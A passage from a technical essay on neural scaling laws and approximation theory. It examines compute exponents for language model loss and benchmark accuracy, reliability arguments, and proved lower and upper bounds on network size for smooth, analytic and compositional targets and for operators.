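Thompson and colleagues did not expect anyone to spend the projected amounts. They concluded that progress would need much more efficient methods, and they thought such methods were possible because the measured exponents were well above four.

### The twentieth power and the bent curve

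In an essay for Forethought, Toby Ord uses both readings and distinguishes between them. He starts with OpenAI's charts for o1, an early reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before answering. Its accuracy on a competition for strong high school mathematicians rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, both in training and in running the model. Ord describes this as exponentially more compute for linear gains, which he associates with brute-force search.

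For the loss curves, he defines accuracy as the reciprocal of test loss. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050, compute then grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. He acknowledges that this is polynomial, which is better than exponential. But the problems that computer scientists regard as tractable rarely have powers above 3, and he argues that one with a power of 20 would rarely count. This is a fair point about practical cost, because polynomial growth can still make the next halving of loss unaffordable.

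Ord concludes from the compute curve in Hoffmann and colleagues, which bends on logarithmic axes, that compute grows faster than polynomially. This is correct for total loss, because compute in the fitted formula is (K/(L − E))^p, which grows without bound as L approaches the floor E of 1.69 nats. Ord's measure of accuracy, 1/L, therefore can't exceed about 0.59, and no polynomial in 1/L can describe the compute needed to approach that limit. But the bend comes only from the floor, so it is not evidence that compute grows exponentially in 1/ε.

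In February 2026 Ord clarified his position on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026). He is neutral on whether the loss curves will continue to hold. He claims that adding more processors is becoming a weaker source of useful capabilities, first in pretraining (the initial training on text) and soon in reinforcement learning, where the model practices tasks and learns from its successes. He estimated that the boost from adding compute would be about half as strong as it had been since 2020, and expected appreciable slowing in 2027 or later. He acknowledged that new ways of using compute might keep arriving, which would make the long-run trend a series of stacked S-curves.

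In the thread, Ben West cited OpenAI's argument that the value of better models grows exponentially too, and that revenue had roughly tripled each year along with compute. Ord answered that this would imply an exponent of almost exactly 1 between compute and revenue, compared with 0.05 between compute and loss. He found that hard to believe as a causal law and thought it more likely that revenue determined how much compute OpenAI could buy. Another commenter, Nick Laing, called two similar graphs over a couple of years very weak evidence. Ord and Laing seem right about this, but West's underlying question remains, because the compute needed to reach a lower loss doesn't determine whether the lower loss is worth buying. Ord's essay also concedes that real-world effects may scale much better than the technical measures do.

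### From compute to benchmark scores

A straight line like the one for o1 can appear even when compute is a power of inverse error. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, carried out 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters and up to 350 billion tokens, and tested the models on twelve benchmarks. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, accuracy followed

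−ln Q = a/C^γ

where Q now runs from 0 to 1, with 0 standing for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and a and γ depend on the benchmark. They fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and used it to predict runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average miss was 2 percentage points, although for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it was 5.6. A more flexible curve with a break point missed by 2.5 points on average, so the data don't single out this formula.

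The formula gives an S-shaped curve. Its slope against ln C is γ·Q·(−ln Q), which is steepest at an accuracy of 37 percent and stays within 17 percent of its maximum from 20 to 60 percent. In that range accuracy rises almost linearly with ln C, so compute appears to grow exponentially with accuracy in percentage points. Near a perfect score, −ln Q is almost equal to the error rate 1 − Q, so the formula becomes 1 − Q ≈ a/C^γ, and compute grows as the power 1/γ of the inverse error rate.

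By the formula with γ = 0.25, for example, going from 20 to 60 percent accuracy takes about 100 times the compute, going from 60 to 90 percent takes about 550 times, and going from 90 to 99 percent takes a further 12,000 times. Extending the straight line would put a perfect score at only 100 times the compute needed for 60 percent. The trend that people call exponential therefore underestimates the compute needed for high accuracy. Mislabeled questions would make the last few points even harder to gain because they limit the maximum score.

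Deriving a benchmark's exponent 1/γ from the loss exponent p requires a rule that converts loss into accuracy. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the usual assumptions, which are that average validation loss is enough to predict the score on every task and that the relation is a logistic curve, which rises from chance and levels off. If both held, the compute needed for any score could be calculated by combining the logistic curve with the formula relating loss to compute.

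The first assumption holds fairly well while the training data stay the same, but it can fail when the data change. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes earlier evidence that, with the data fixed, loss tracks capability across changes in model size, architecture and how the text is split into tokens. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) had to fit a separate curve for each benchmark and each data set, because the relation varied significantly with the data pool and selection method. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites models with identical pretraining loss but substantially different scores, and machine translation cases where loss kept falling while translation quality got worse.

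*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reports that scores improved smoothly and predictably as loss fell on only 18 of 46 tasks from an earlier study. On the others, scores were noisy, moved in both directions, jumped suddenly, got worse or showed no trend. Lourie and colleagues also found that the choice of validation text could reverse a comparison. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one training corpus looked better than another when they measured loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. Some of the irregularity comes from the measurements. Scores on a test of common-sense questions moved in both directions in one study but scaled cleanly in another, and scores on a reading test that had shown no trend did show one over a wider range of losses.

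These results weaken any argument that goes from a loss exponent to the compute needed for a task. They don't show that tasks need little compute, since a task score can stall while loss falls. But better-chosen data can raise a score without lowering average loss, and an exponent for average loss can't capture that gain.

### Small exponents and scientific reliability

Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, argue from scaling exponents that raising language models to scientific standards of reliability is "intractable by any reasonable measure". They compare language models with Monte Carlo simulation, which estimates quantities by random sampling. Its error falls as the inverse square root of the number of samples, so reducing the error tenfold takes 100 times the compute, which scientists already regard as computationally demanding. For language models,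 with an exponent of 0.1, which they call generous, the same reduction takes 10^10 times the resources. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050 for compute, it takes 10^20 times.

They say that models have not reached a wall, which they define as a point where the exponent changes sign and more resources make results worse. They also point out that simulations on a regular grid do even worse in high dimensions, since a standard method's error exponent is below 0.1 once the problem has more than 20 dimensions.

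The arithmetic is right, but the exponent of 0.050 describes total loss. Cutting a total loss of 2 nats tenfold would leave 0.2 nats, far below the 1.69 nats that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated for a perfect model of their text. By their formula, cutting reducible loss tenfold takes about 3 million times the compute. Starting from Chinchilla, that is about 2 × 10^30 FLOP, which is 13 or 14 orders of magnitude less than the factor of 10^20 implies.

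Coveney and Succi warn that equating loss with approximation error is "not entirely correct". A slightly wrong prediction of the next word is often harmless, especially in a chain of reasoning that the model can revise, and pushing the loss too low can make results worse. They argue from this that a falling loss doesn't establish success, but the same reasoning counts equally against their own conclusion, because a slowly falling loss doesn't establish that reliability improves slowly. They expect the distinction between loss and approximation error to disappear for quantitative scientific tasks, but the exponents in their argument come from loss curves rather than from error rates on such tasks.

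A different reply is that small improvements per step matter a great deal over long tasks. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a model that gets each step right with probability q, independently of the others, and can't correct mistakes. It completes H steps with probability q^H, so the length at which it succeeds with probability s is

H = ln s / ln q

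At s = 0.5, raising the step accuracy q from 99 to 99.5 percent doubles the length H from 69 steps to 138. When the step error 1 − q is small, H is about 0.69/(1 − q), so halving the step error roughly doubles H.

Measuring progress by task length changes the benefit we count, but not the exponent. If the step error falls as C^(−1/p), then H grows as C^(1/p), and the compute for tasks of length H grows as H^p. With p = 6.5, doubling the length would still take about 91 times the compute. The argument therefore depends on value, since tasks twice as long may be worth much more than a loss reduction of a few hundredths of a nat. Requiring higher reliability also sharply reduces the length of task a model can complete. With the same q, a model that completes 69 steps half the time completes only one step with 99 percent reliability.

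Sinha and colleagues then tested models on long tasks by giving them a dictionary that assigned whole numbers to words and asking them to keep a running total as new words came in. Nearly all the models got the first step right, but even the best model tested, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer. Accuracy per step also fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Increasing model size did not fix this, but training models to reason before answering did. DeepSeek-V3, answering directly, could not complete four steps in one turn, while its reasoning version, R1, completed over 100. A pretraining loss curve doesn't cover that gain, because it came from a change of method.

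In the 2026 thread, Tremlett and Ord report evidence of a departure in the other direction. Ord had used a constant failure rate to model data on AI agents from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. He was convinced by Gus Hamilton's reanalysis, in which the failure rate declines over a task. Hamilton's estimates of the task length at 99 percent reliability differ from METR's by a factor of 20. The available data evidently provide little information about the high reliability that Coveney and Succi had in mind.

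High reliability may also come from checking answers rather than from a lower error on each attempt. Coveney and Succi suggest something similar, with a language model proposing steps and other components evaluating them. Suppose a checker always recognizes a correct answer, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability q. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − q)^k, so reaching a failure rate of ε takes

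k = ln(1/ε) / ln(1/(1 − q))

attempts. With q = 0.5, ten attempts bring the failure rate below 0.1 percent. For a single problem, the compute for running the model then grows only as log(1/ε), which is far slower than any power.

The gain is smaller across a whole benchmark because some problems have a very low q. If q is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), which is a power law with exponent 1. Krajewski and colleagues saw roughly a power law on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The negative logarithm of the pass rate fell as a power of the number of attempts, and it fell faster for models with more training compute. A score therefore depends on the compute used to run the model as well as the compute used to train it. Checking helps only where someone can build a reliable checker.

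Since these arguments appeared, scores have risen much faster than the loss exponents alone would suggest. When Phan and colleagues introduced *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of very difficult questions from many disciplines, in January 2025, the best model scored 8 percent. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 74.2 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 using tools. The error rate fell from 92 to about 26 percent, a factor of 3.6. Under Ord's twentieth power, that reduction would have taken about 10^11 times the compute. At the fourfold yearly growth in training compute that Ord cites from Epoch AI, compute would have grown about 13-fold over those 22 months.

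The gains came from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning when the model runs, and access to tools, as well as from pretraining compute. Ord attributes most of the recent gains in reasoning to the compute used when the model runs. The scores therefore don't refute the pretraining curves, and we can't derive a new compute exponent from them without a figure for all the compute involved. But they are evidence against using the pretraining exponent to predict when a task will become feasible. Coveney and Succi left reasoning models out of their analysis, though they thought it "highly unlikely" that agents built from language models would scale sustainably. An error rate of 26 percent is still far from the reliability they asked for, but models reached it without a tenfold cut in loss.

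## How many parameters a smooth target needs

Establishing a lower bound on the compute needed for a given accuracy takes a proof, because training runs cannot provide one. The classical proofs cover only approximation error. They show that the number of parameters N a model needs to approximate every function in a class must grow as a power of inverse error. Unless stated otherwise, ε is now the largest error over all inputs.

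### From a grid to a power

Suppose a target f takes d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and outputs one number. Suppose also that f is Lipschitz with constant 1, meaning that changing every input by at most h never changes the output by more than h. Cutting each axis into 1/ε equal intervals divides the input space into (1/ε)^d cells. A table of f's values at one corner of each cell is never wrong by more than ε, so (1/ε)^d numbers are enough.

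With one input and ε = 0.01, the table has 100 entries. With ten inputs, the table needs 10^10 entries even at ε = 0.1. Halving ε to 0.05 multiplies the number of entries by 2^10, or 1,024, to about 10^13.

Smoother targets need fewer cells, because each cell can hold a polynomial instead of a single value. Suppose that all derivatives of f up to order r are at most 1 in size. A Taylor polynomial of degree r − 1 matches the value and the first r − 1 derivatives of f at one point. In a cell of width h, its error is at most a constant times h^r. Cells of width about ε^(1/r) are therefore small enough, and the number of parameters is

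N ≈ ε^(−d/r)

up to a constant that depends on d and r. Setting r = 1 gives back the table. Halving ε multiplies N by 2^(d/r):

| Inputs d | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.07 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 32 | 2 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | about 10^15 | 1,024 |
| 784 (a 28 × 28 image) | about 10^236 | about 10^118 | about 4 × 10^23 |

The growth down each column is the curse of dimensionality. Extra smoothness offsets it, since only the ratio d/r matters for the exponent.

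Ordinary polynomials and the piecewise polynomials that engineers use in simulations have the same rate when error is measured as root-mean-square error (Mao and Xu, 2026, *Do Neural Networks Really Beat the Curse of Dimensionality?*). Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, showed that networks of ReLU units can match it up to a logarithmic factor. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. Yarotsky's network computes a Taylor polynomial for each grid point and smoothly blends neighboring polynomials. The blending requires multiplication, which the network can carry out to within δ using about log(1/δ) units. The whole network needs at most a constant times ε^(−d/r)·(ln(1/ε) + 1) weights.

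A stricter measure of error raises the exponent. In *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU neural networks in W^{s,p} norms*, Gühring, Kutyniok and Petersen (2019) required the network to match the target's slopes as well as its values, as some physics applications do. Their construction has exponent d/(r − 1) instead of d/r. With ten inputs (d = 10) and two derivatives (r = 2), the exponent rises from 5 to 10.

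### Why a lower bound needs a condition

These are all upper bounds. A lower bound has to hold for every method that describes the target with N numbers, and without further conditions one number is enough to reach any accuracy. The survey *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) explains why. For any ε > 0, there is a finite list of functions that includes an approximation within ε of each function in the smoothness class. A continuous curve can pass through every function on the list, so a single parameter, the position along the curve, can pick out an approximation to any target.

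Mao and Xu give an explicit example with three parameters:

θ₁·cos(θ₂·cos(⌊θ₃x⌋))

The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down. With suitable parameters, this formula can approximate any continuous function of one variable on the interval from 0 to 1 as closely as we like. The rounding turns the function into a staircase, θ₃ sets the number of steps, and θ₁ sets the overall scale. A suitable θ₂, typically enormous, puts every step at nearly the right height. The digits of θ₂ store the information that a table would store in many entries.

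### The bound for continuous methods

In *Optimal nonlinear approximation* (1989), DeVore, Howard and Micchelli excluded such tricks by requiring the parameters to depend continuously on the target, so that a small enough change in the target changes the parameters only slightly. As Yarotsky states their theorem, the step from the parameters back to a function can be anything at all. Under this condition,

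N ≥ c·ε^(−d/r)

for some constant c > 0. Apart from the constant, no continuous method needs fewer parameters than a grid of polynomials.

The proof uses the Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology. Suppose we assign N numbers continuously to every point on the surface of a ball in N + 1 dimensions. Then some pair of opposite points gets the same N numbers. With N = 2, this means that at any moment two opposite points on the Earth have the same temperature and the same air pressure. Siegel (2024), in *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Manifold Widths of Sobolev and Besov Spaces*, gives a short version of the argument. For the largest error it can be simplified further:

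1. Put smooth bumps in N + 1 separate cells of a grid, each falling to zero at the edge of its cell. The cells have width about N^(−1/d). Keeping all derivatives up to order r below 1 limits the height of the bumps to about h = c·N^(−r/d).
2. Multiply each bump by a coefficient between −1 and 1, with at least one coefficient equal to 1 or −1, and add them up. The possible lists of coefficients form the surface of a cube in N + 1 dimensions, which we can deform continuously into a sphere. Every list gives a target in the class.
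3. By the Borsuk–Ulam theorem, some target f and its opposite −f get the same N parameters, and so the same approximation.
4. At the peak of a full-height bump, f and −f differ by 2h. The approximation therefore misses at least one of them by h or more.

So the error on the worst target is at least c·N^(−r/d), and solving for N gives the bound. Siegel proved that the same rate holds for average measures of error, including cases that earlier proofs had left open.

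Continuity is a reasonable requirement for a practical method, because parameters that jump when the target barely changes are hard to fit to noisy data. Ordinary gradient descent on a network of smooth units meets this requirement if the starting weights, training inputs and number of steps are fixed in advance, so the bound applies in that case. But keeping the best of several runs can introduce jumps, and Yarotsky cites earlier work showing that the best possible weights can also jump, even in a network with one hidden layer.

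Selecting a network that doesn't vary continuously with the target can save parameters. For Lipschitz functions of one variable, the bound for continuous selection is c/ε, but Yarotsky built networks with about 1/(ε·ln(1/ε)) weights. Each network starts with a coarse fit made of straight segments, then wires each segment to a correction from a shared library of small shapes. At ε = 10^(−6), his construction uses about 286,000 segments and at most 2,187 shapes, while the plain grid has a million cells. A tiny change in the target can switch a segment to another shape, so the wiring changes abruptly. *Nonlinear Approximation and (Deep) ReLU Networks* (2019) contains a different logarithmic saving that is also impossible with continuous selection.

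### The bound for ReLU networks

Without continuity, a lower bound has to use a property of the model. For ReLU networks, Yarotsky used the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points at which a yes-or-no model can produce every possible pattern of answers by changing its weights. A network becomes a yes-or-no model if we check only whether its output is above a threshold.

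If each of m cells either contains a bump of height h or is empty, there are 2^m possible targets. Suppose one network architecture, with weights chosen for each target, can approximate all of them to within h/3. Its output is then above h/2 at the center of every cell with a bump and below h/2 at the center of every empty one. The architecture can therefore produce all 2^m patterns, so its VC dimension is at least m. As before, smoothness limits h to about m^(−r/d), so m is about ε^(−d/r).

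An earlier theorem limits the VC dimension of a ReLU network with N weights to a constant times N². Combining the two gives

N ≥ c·ε^(−d/(2r))

For a Lipschitz target with ten inputs, halving ε multiplies this bound by 32, compared with 1,024 under the continuity assumption. The difference matters only for very deep networks. If the depth grows no faster than a power of log(1/ε), Yarotsky's argument gives ε^(−d/r) again, up to logarithmic factors. *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (Siegel, 2022) proves that very deep networks reach the lower exponent, but their parameters need more digits as ε shrinks, so using fewer parameters doesn't reduce the total number of bits.

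### Barron's theorem

Since the curse of dimensionality comes from the size of the smoothness class, a smaller class may escape it. In 1993 the statistician Andrew Barron found one for networks with a single hidden layer. Write the target as a combination of waves, where f̂(ω) is the amplitude of the wave with frequency ω, and let

M = ∫ |ω|·|f̂(ω)| dω

This is a Fourier norm that gives more weight to higher frequencies. Barron proved that some network with n hidden units has a root-mean-square error of at most a constant times M/√n. The number of units needed is therefore at most about

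n ≈ (M/ε)²

whatever the dimension. Each unit has d + 2 parameters, so the number of parameters grows only in proportion to d for a given M. Halving the error takes four times as many, whether the target has 10 inputs or 784.

*Comparison of Worst Case Errors in Linear and Neural Network Approximation* (Kůrková and Sanguineti, 2002) describes how Barron compared this with linear methods, which combine functions chosen before the target is known. For the same class, the worst-case error of a linear method with n functions falls no faster than about n^(−1/d). The network avoids this limit because its hidden units can depend on the target.

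The proof works by random sampling. A target with finite M is a scaled average of simple functions that hidden units can compute, each varying in only one direction. If we draw n of these functions at random, in proportion to their weight in the average, and take their scaled average, the expected squared error falls as 1/n regardless of dimension, as in Monte Carlo simulation. At least one possible sample of n functions must have an error no larger than the expected error, so a network with that error exists, though the proof doesn't show that training would find it.

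Keeping the norm M small limits fine detail. For a single wave, M is proportional to the frequency, so doubling the frequency quadruples the number of units in the bound. Irregular detail increases M much more. For a grid of bumps of width w and height h, each pointing up or down at random, M is typically about h·w^(−d/2−1), so keeping M below 1 limits the height to about w^(d/2+1). Bounding r derivatives limits the height to about w^r. For these targets, Barron's condition is therefore about as strict as requiring d/2 + 1 bounded derivatives, or 6 derivatives for ten inputs and 393 for a 28 × 28 image.

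Substituting r = d/2 + 1 into the classical rate ε^(−d/r) gives an exponent of 2d/(d + 2), which is just below 2 for large d. The dimension seems to drop out because the required smoothness rises with it. Mao and Xu reach a similar conclusion by counting the bits needed to specify a member of each class to within ε. Up to logarithmic factors, Barron's class takes as many bits as a class with smoothness d/2 + 1. They argue that the dimension-free rate comes from a smaller class of targets rather than any superiority of neural networks. The rate is useful only when M is moderate, and M can grow quickly with dimension.

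### The worst target and a given target

The lower bounds from continuity and from the VC dimension concern only the worst target in the class, and which target is worst can depend on the method and on ε. The bounds therefore don't show that any particular target needs many parameters.

For example, take the function

f(x) = (x₁² + x₂² + … + x₁₀²)/20

The sum of the squares of ten inputs, each between 0 and 1, is a Lipschitz function of ten variables. Methods whose parameters vary continuously with the target need about 10^60 parameters, up to a constant, to approximate every function in this class to within ε = 10^(−6). But this particular function needs far fewer, because Yarotsky showed that a network can approximate x² by adding up sawtooth functions, each with twice as many teeth as the last. Each added sawtooth takes a few units and divides the error by four, so nine sawtooths bring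 the error in x² below 10^(−6). A few hundred units are enough for all ten inputs, and halving ε adds at most one sawtooth per input.

This target is very smooth, but a rough target can also need few parameters. Suppose the bumps in a grid alternate between up and down, like the colors on a chessboard. This target has the same fine detail as the hardest members of the class, but a deep network can compute each bump's direction from its position, without storing a table. The same is true of any pattern that a short and fast program can compute. But almost all of the 2^m patterns on m cells follow no short rule, and writing one down takes nearly m bits. The lower bounds hold because the class contains these irregular patterns.

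Some individual targets provably need many units at many levels of accuracy. Yarotsky constructed one by adding together hard functions for a sequence of shrinking errors. At each error ε in the sequence, a network needs at least ε^(−d/(9r)) units, even if the designer tailors its architecture to the target. With ten inputs and r = 1, the exponent is about 1.1, far below the 10 in the bound for continuous methods. This result doesn't show that any other function in the class needs as many units.

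For ReLU networks of fixed depth, however, Yarotsky proved a power law that applies to every target with continuous second derivatives, unless its graph is completely flat. Along any line through the input space, the output of a ReLU network consists of straight pieces. A network with U units and k layers, counting the input and output layers, has at most (2U)^(k−2) pieces. Following a curve to within ε takes about ε^(−1/2) pieces, so

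U ≥ c·ε^(−1/(2(k−2)))

The exponent is 1/2 with one hidden layer (k = 3) and 1/20 with ten. The network for x² avoids this bound because its depth grows as log(1/ε). So even a power law that holds for every curved target can stop applying when the method changes.

*Neural Network Approximation* treats a function class as a statement of what we know about the target in advance. If we know only that the target is smooth, the worst case limits the accuracy we can guarantee. But a language model only has to approximate human text well, not every equally smooth function. In Hoffmann and colleagues' fit, halving the parameter term of the loss takes 7.7 times as many parameters, about the rate for a Lipschitz function of three variables. The comparison is loose because the loss measures error differently, but a language model's input can contain thousands of tokens. Over the range of those runs,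 text was evidently far easier to approximate than the worst Lipschitz function of so many inputs. Perhaps this is because the data have a much lower intrinsic dimension, meaning that a few variables are enough to describe where they lie.

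## Targets that cost much less or much more than a power

If all we know about a target is that it has r bounded derivatives, a network needs about ε^(−d/r) parameters to approximate it. For some targets with extra structure, the number of parameters can grow as slowly as a power of log(1/ε). When the input is a whole function rather than a fixed list of numbers, it can grow exponentially in a power of 1/ε. Unless stated otherwise, ε is still the largest error over all inputs, and the results are about the size of the network rather than the compute needed to train it.

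### Squaring by folding

Yarotsky built his network for x², with x between 0 and 1, from one tent-shaped function g. It rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Three ReLU units are enough to compute it:

g(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) + 2·ReLU(x − 1)

As x goes from 0 to 1, g(x) covers the same interval twice, once going up and once coming down. Applying g to its own output therefore gives two teeth instead of one, and each further application doubles the number of teeth. The function g_s, which is g applied s times, is a sawtooth with 2^(s−1) teeth of height 1.

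The network corrects a straight line with these sawtooths:

1. Start with the line f₀(x) = x, which meets x² at 0 and 1. It is too high by x − x², which is at most 1/4.
2. Subtract g₁(x)/4. The result has two straight pieces and meets the curve at 0, 1/2 and 1. In the middle of each piece it is 1/16 too high.
3. Subtract g₂(x)/16. Its two teeth correct both midpoints at once, leaving four pieces and an error of 1/64.
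4. Continue in the same way. After m steps,

f_m(x) = x − g₁(x)/4 − g₂(x)/4² − … − g_m(x)/4^m

and the largest error is 2^(−2m−2).

The gap between a parabola and a chord depends only on the chord's width, so all the gaps at a given step have the same height and one sawtooth can correct every midpoint.

The nine steps needed for an error below 10^(−6) take 27 units. A ReLU network with one hidden layer needs roughly one unit for each straight piece. If its pieces join points on the curve, it needs about 500 pieces for the same accuracy. Shifting the pieces slightly off the curve reduces this to about 350, but the number still grows as 1/√ε. As ε shrinks, the deep network needs more layers but not wider ones. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) gives a version with at most five units in each layer.

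*Neural Approximation by Function Composition* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) studies sums like f_m, in which one piecewise-linear function is applied repeatedly and the corrections shrink by a fixed factor at each step. The only functions with three continuous derivatives that such sums can produce are polynomials of degree at most two. For x², the error can't shrink by more than a factor of four per step in the long run. These limits don't apply to ReLU networks in general, which can combine several such sums.

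They then replaced ReLU with a smooth unit that outputs √(1 + t²) − 1 for positive t and zero otherwise. Each repetition now roughly squares the error, so the number of repetitions grows only as log log(1/ε), and no weight is larger than 4. The table compares the three methods for x².

| Largest error | Straight pieces, one hidden layer | Repetitions with ReLU | Repetitions with the smooth unit |
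|---|---|---|---|
| 10^(−2) | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 10^(−6) | 500 | 9 | 4 |
| 10^(−12) | 500,000 | 19 | 5 |
| 10^(−24) | 5 × 10^11 | 39 | 6 |

A network whose units could square their inputs would need just one unit. The growth rate therefore depends on both the target and the operations the network can perform.

### From squares to analytic functions

A network that can square can also multiply, because

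xy = ((x + y)² − x² − y²)/2

Multiplying two numbers takes three squaring networks, so it also takes a number of units proportional to log(1/ε). Repeated multiplication gives monomials such as x₁²x₂, and sums of monomials give polynomials. *Deep Neural Network Approximation Theory* (2019) builds up from squares in this order, ending with sine and cosine waves. Because cos(π·g_s(x)) equals cos(2^s·πx), doubling a wave's frequency takes only one more application of g, while it quadruples the number of units in Barron's bound for one hidden layer.

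Analytic functions are those that equal a power series, an endless sum of monomials, near each point. E and Wang (2018), in *Exponential Convergence of the Deep Neural Network Approximation for Analytic Functions*, consider a single series in d variables that converges absolutely when every input is between −1 and 1. They approximate it on a slightly smaller cube, where no input exceeds 1 − δ in size:

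1. Drop every monomial of degree above p. On the smaller cube the dropped part is at most a constant times (1 − δ)^p, so a degree p proportional to log(1/ε) is enough.
2. The number of monomials left is about p^d/d! for large p.
3. Each monomial takes at most p − 1 multiplications, and each multiplication takes about log(1/ε) layers.

Multiplying these together gives a depth of about (log 1/ε)^(d+2). E and Wang state the bound with the power 2d, which is at least as large for two or more variables, and their network has a fixed width of d + 4. Huang and Zhang describe later ReLU networks, by Opschoor, Schwab and Zech, whose size grows as (log 1/ε)^(d+1) under somewhat different assumptions. Huang and Zhang's own networks use smooth units, which reduce the power to d. These are all upper bounds, and Huang and Zhang prove no matching lower bound for their networks.

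The dimension d now appears in the exponent of the logarithm instead of the exponent of 1/ε, but it still has a large effect on the size. With an exponent of d + 1, doubling the number of correct digits multiplies the size by 8 for two inputs, about 2,000 for ten and about 10^30 for a hundred. E and Wang say their result is significant only in low dimension. Even with ten inputs, and ignoring constants, (ln 1/ε)^11 is larger than (1/ε)² until the error falls to about 4 × 10^(−7).

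A polylogarithmic cost can also look like a power law if the runs cover only a narrow range of errors. On logarithmic axes, the slope of (ln 1/ε)^11 against 1/ε is 11/ln(1/ε), which falls from 1.6 at an error of 10^(−3) to 0.8 at 10^(−6). Between 10^(−3) and 10^(−4), though, the curve stays within about 12 percent of the power law that joins its ends.

Depth increases in these constructions because ReLU is made of straight pieces. *On the approximation of functions by tanh neural networks* (2021) shows that with the smooth tanh unit, two hidden layers are enough for the error to fall exponentially on analytic functions. The target's smoothness matters more than the unit's. Yarotsky proved that for some functions with only finitely many derivatives, network size must grow as a power of 1/ε.

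### Structure that removes the curse of dimensionality

For a general analytic function, most of the compute comes from the number of monomials. A target made of a few simple steps can avoid this compute. Suppose a target combines 1,024 inputs in pairs, then combines the 512 results in pairs, and so on until one number is left. It consists of 1,023 two-input functions arranged in ten levels. Suppose each function is Lipschitz with constant 1 and has values between 0 and 1.

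If we store each function as a table accurate to within ε/10, the errors add up to at most ε over the ten levels. Each table has (10/ε)² entries, so at ε = 0.1 the tables have about 10^7 entries in total. A single table for a general Lipschitz function of 1,024 inputs would have 10^1024 entries at the same ε. Halving ε multiplies the total size of the small tables by 4 and the size of the single table by 2^1024.

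This construction requires knowing which inputs to combine. E and Wang credit Poggio and colleagues with the most notable results on compositional targets, but note that we can't calculate how far a given function is from being compositional. The compute exponent of 2 in the example therefore helps little in predicting how much compute an unfamiliar target needs.

Gonon, Graeber and Jentzen (2026), in *The necessity of depth for artificial neural networks*, proved that depth can remove the exponential dependence on dimension for an explicit family of targets:

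f_d(x) = sin(x₁·x₂·…·x_d)

Every input lies between two fixed numbers a and b, at least one of which is greater than 1 in absolute value. Let P_d(L, S, ε) be the smallest number of parameters with which a ReLU network can approximate f_d to within ε, using at most L layers of weights and no weight larger than S in size. Then there is a constant c > 0 such that, for every d, every L and every ε between 0 and 1,

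P_d(L, ∞, ε) ≥ (1 + 1/c)^(d/L)

P_d(c·d²/ε, 1, ε) ≤ c·d³/ε²

If the number of layers is fixed, the number of parameters needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, even if ε stays the same and the weights can be arbitrarily large. With about d²/ε layers, doubling the number of inputs multiplies the upper bound by 8, and halving ε multiplies it by 4.

Counting the straight pieces in a network's output shows why depth helps. Set all d inputs equal to t, so that the target becomes sin(t^d). As t goes from 0 to 2, the sine goes through about 2^d/π half-waves. A network with an error below 1 must rise and fall with each of them, so it needs about one straight piece per half-wave. Since U units in h hidden layers give at most (2U)^h straight pieces, the network needs at least about ½·(2^d/π)^(1/h) units. For 100 inputs, this lower bound is about 2 × 10^29 units with one hidden layer but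 only about 460 with ten.

The paper proves a similar pair of bounds for the plain product x₁·x₂·…·x_d, with an upper bound of c·d³/ε. Networks with larger weights can avoid the factor 1/ε, since chaining Yarotsky's multiplication networks needs at most a constant times d² + d·ln(1/ε) connections. The range of the inputs also matters. Gonon and colleagues note that when all inputs lie between 0 and 1, an earlier construction approximates the product with two hidden layers and a number of units polynomial in d and 1/ε.

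These theorems show that a suitable network exists. Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner (2025) prove in *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* that finding one from samples can be much harder.

### Operators and exponential cost

An operator takes a function as input and returns another function. For example, one operator takes the temperature at every point along a metal rod and returns the temperatures an hour later. Engineers train networks to approximate such operators because solving the equations again for each new input can be slow. The input function has infinitely many degrees of freedom, so the dimension d in the usual bounds is infinite.

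Lanthaler and Stuart (2023), in *The Parametric Complexity of Operator Learning*, consider sets of inputs that contain every function of the form

u = A·(y₁e₁ + 2^(−α)·y₂e₂ + 3^(−α)·y₃e₃ + …)

Here e₁, e₂, … are fixed functions, such as waves of increasing frequency, and each y_j can be any number between 0 and 1. The constant A > 0 sets the overall size, and α > 1 sets how quickly the later terms shrink. Sets of functions defined by a bound on their derivatives typically contain a family like this. The network receives finitely many numbers computed from u by a linear rule.

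They proved that for any number of derivatives r and any δ > 0, there is a target with r derivatives for which a ReLU network needs at least

N ≥ exp(c·ε^(−1/((α+1+δ)r)))

parameters once ε is small enough, where c > 0 is a constant. The target's output is a single number, so the difficulty comes entirely from the input.

The proof begins with an ordinary problem in D variables, using only the first D terms of u. The usual lower bound then becomes roughly

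N ≥ (D^((1+α)r)·ε)^(−γD/r)

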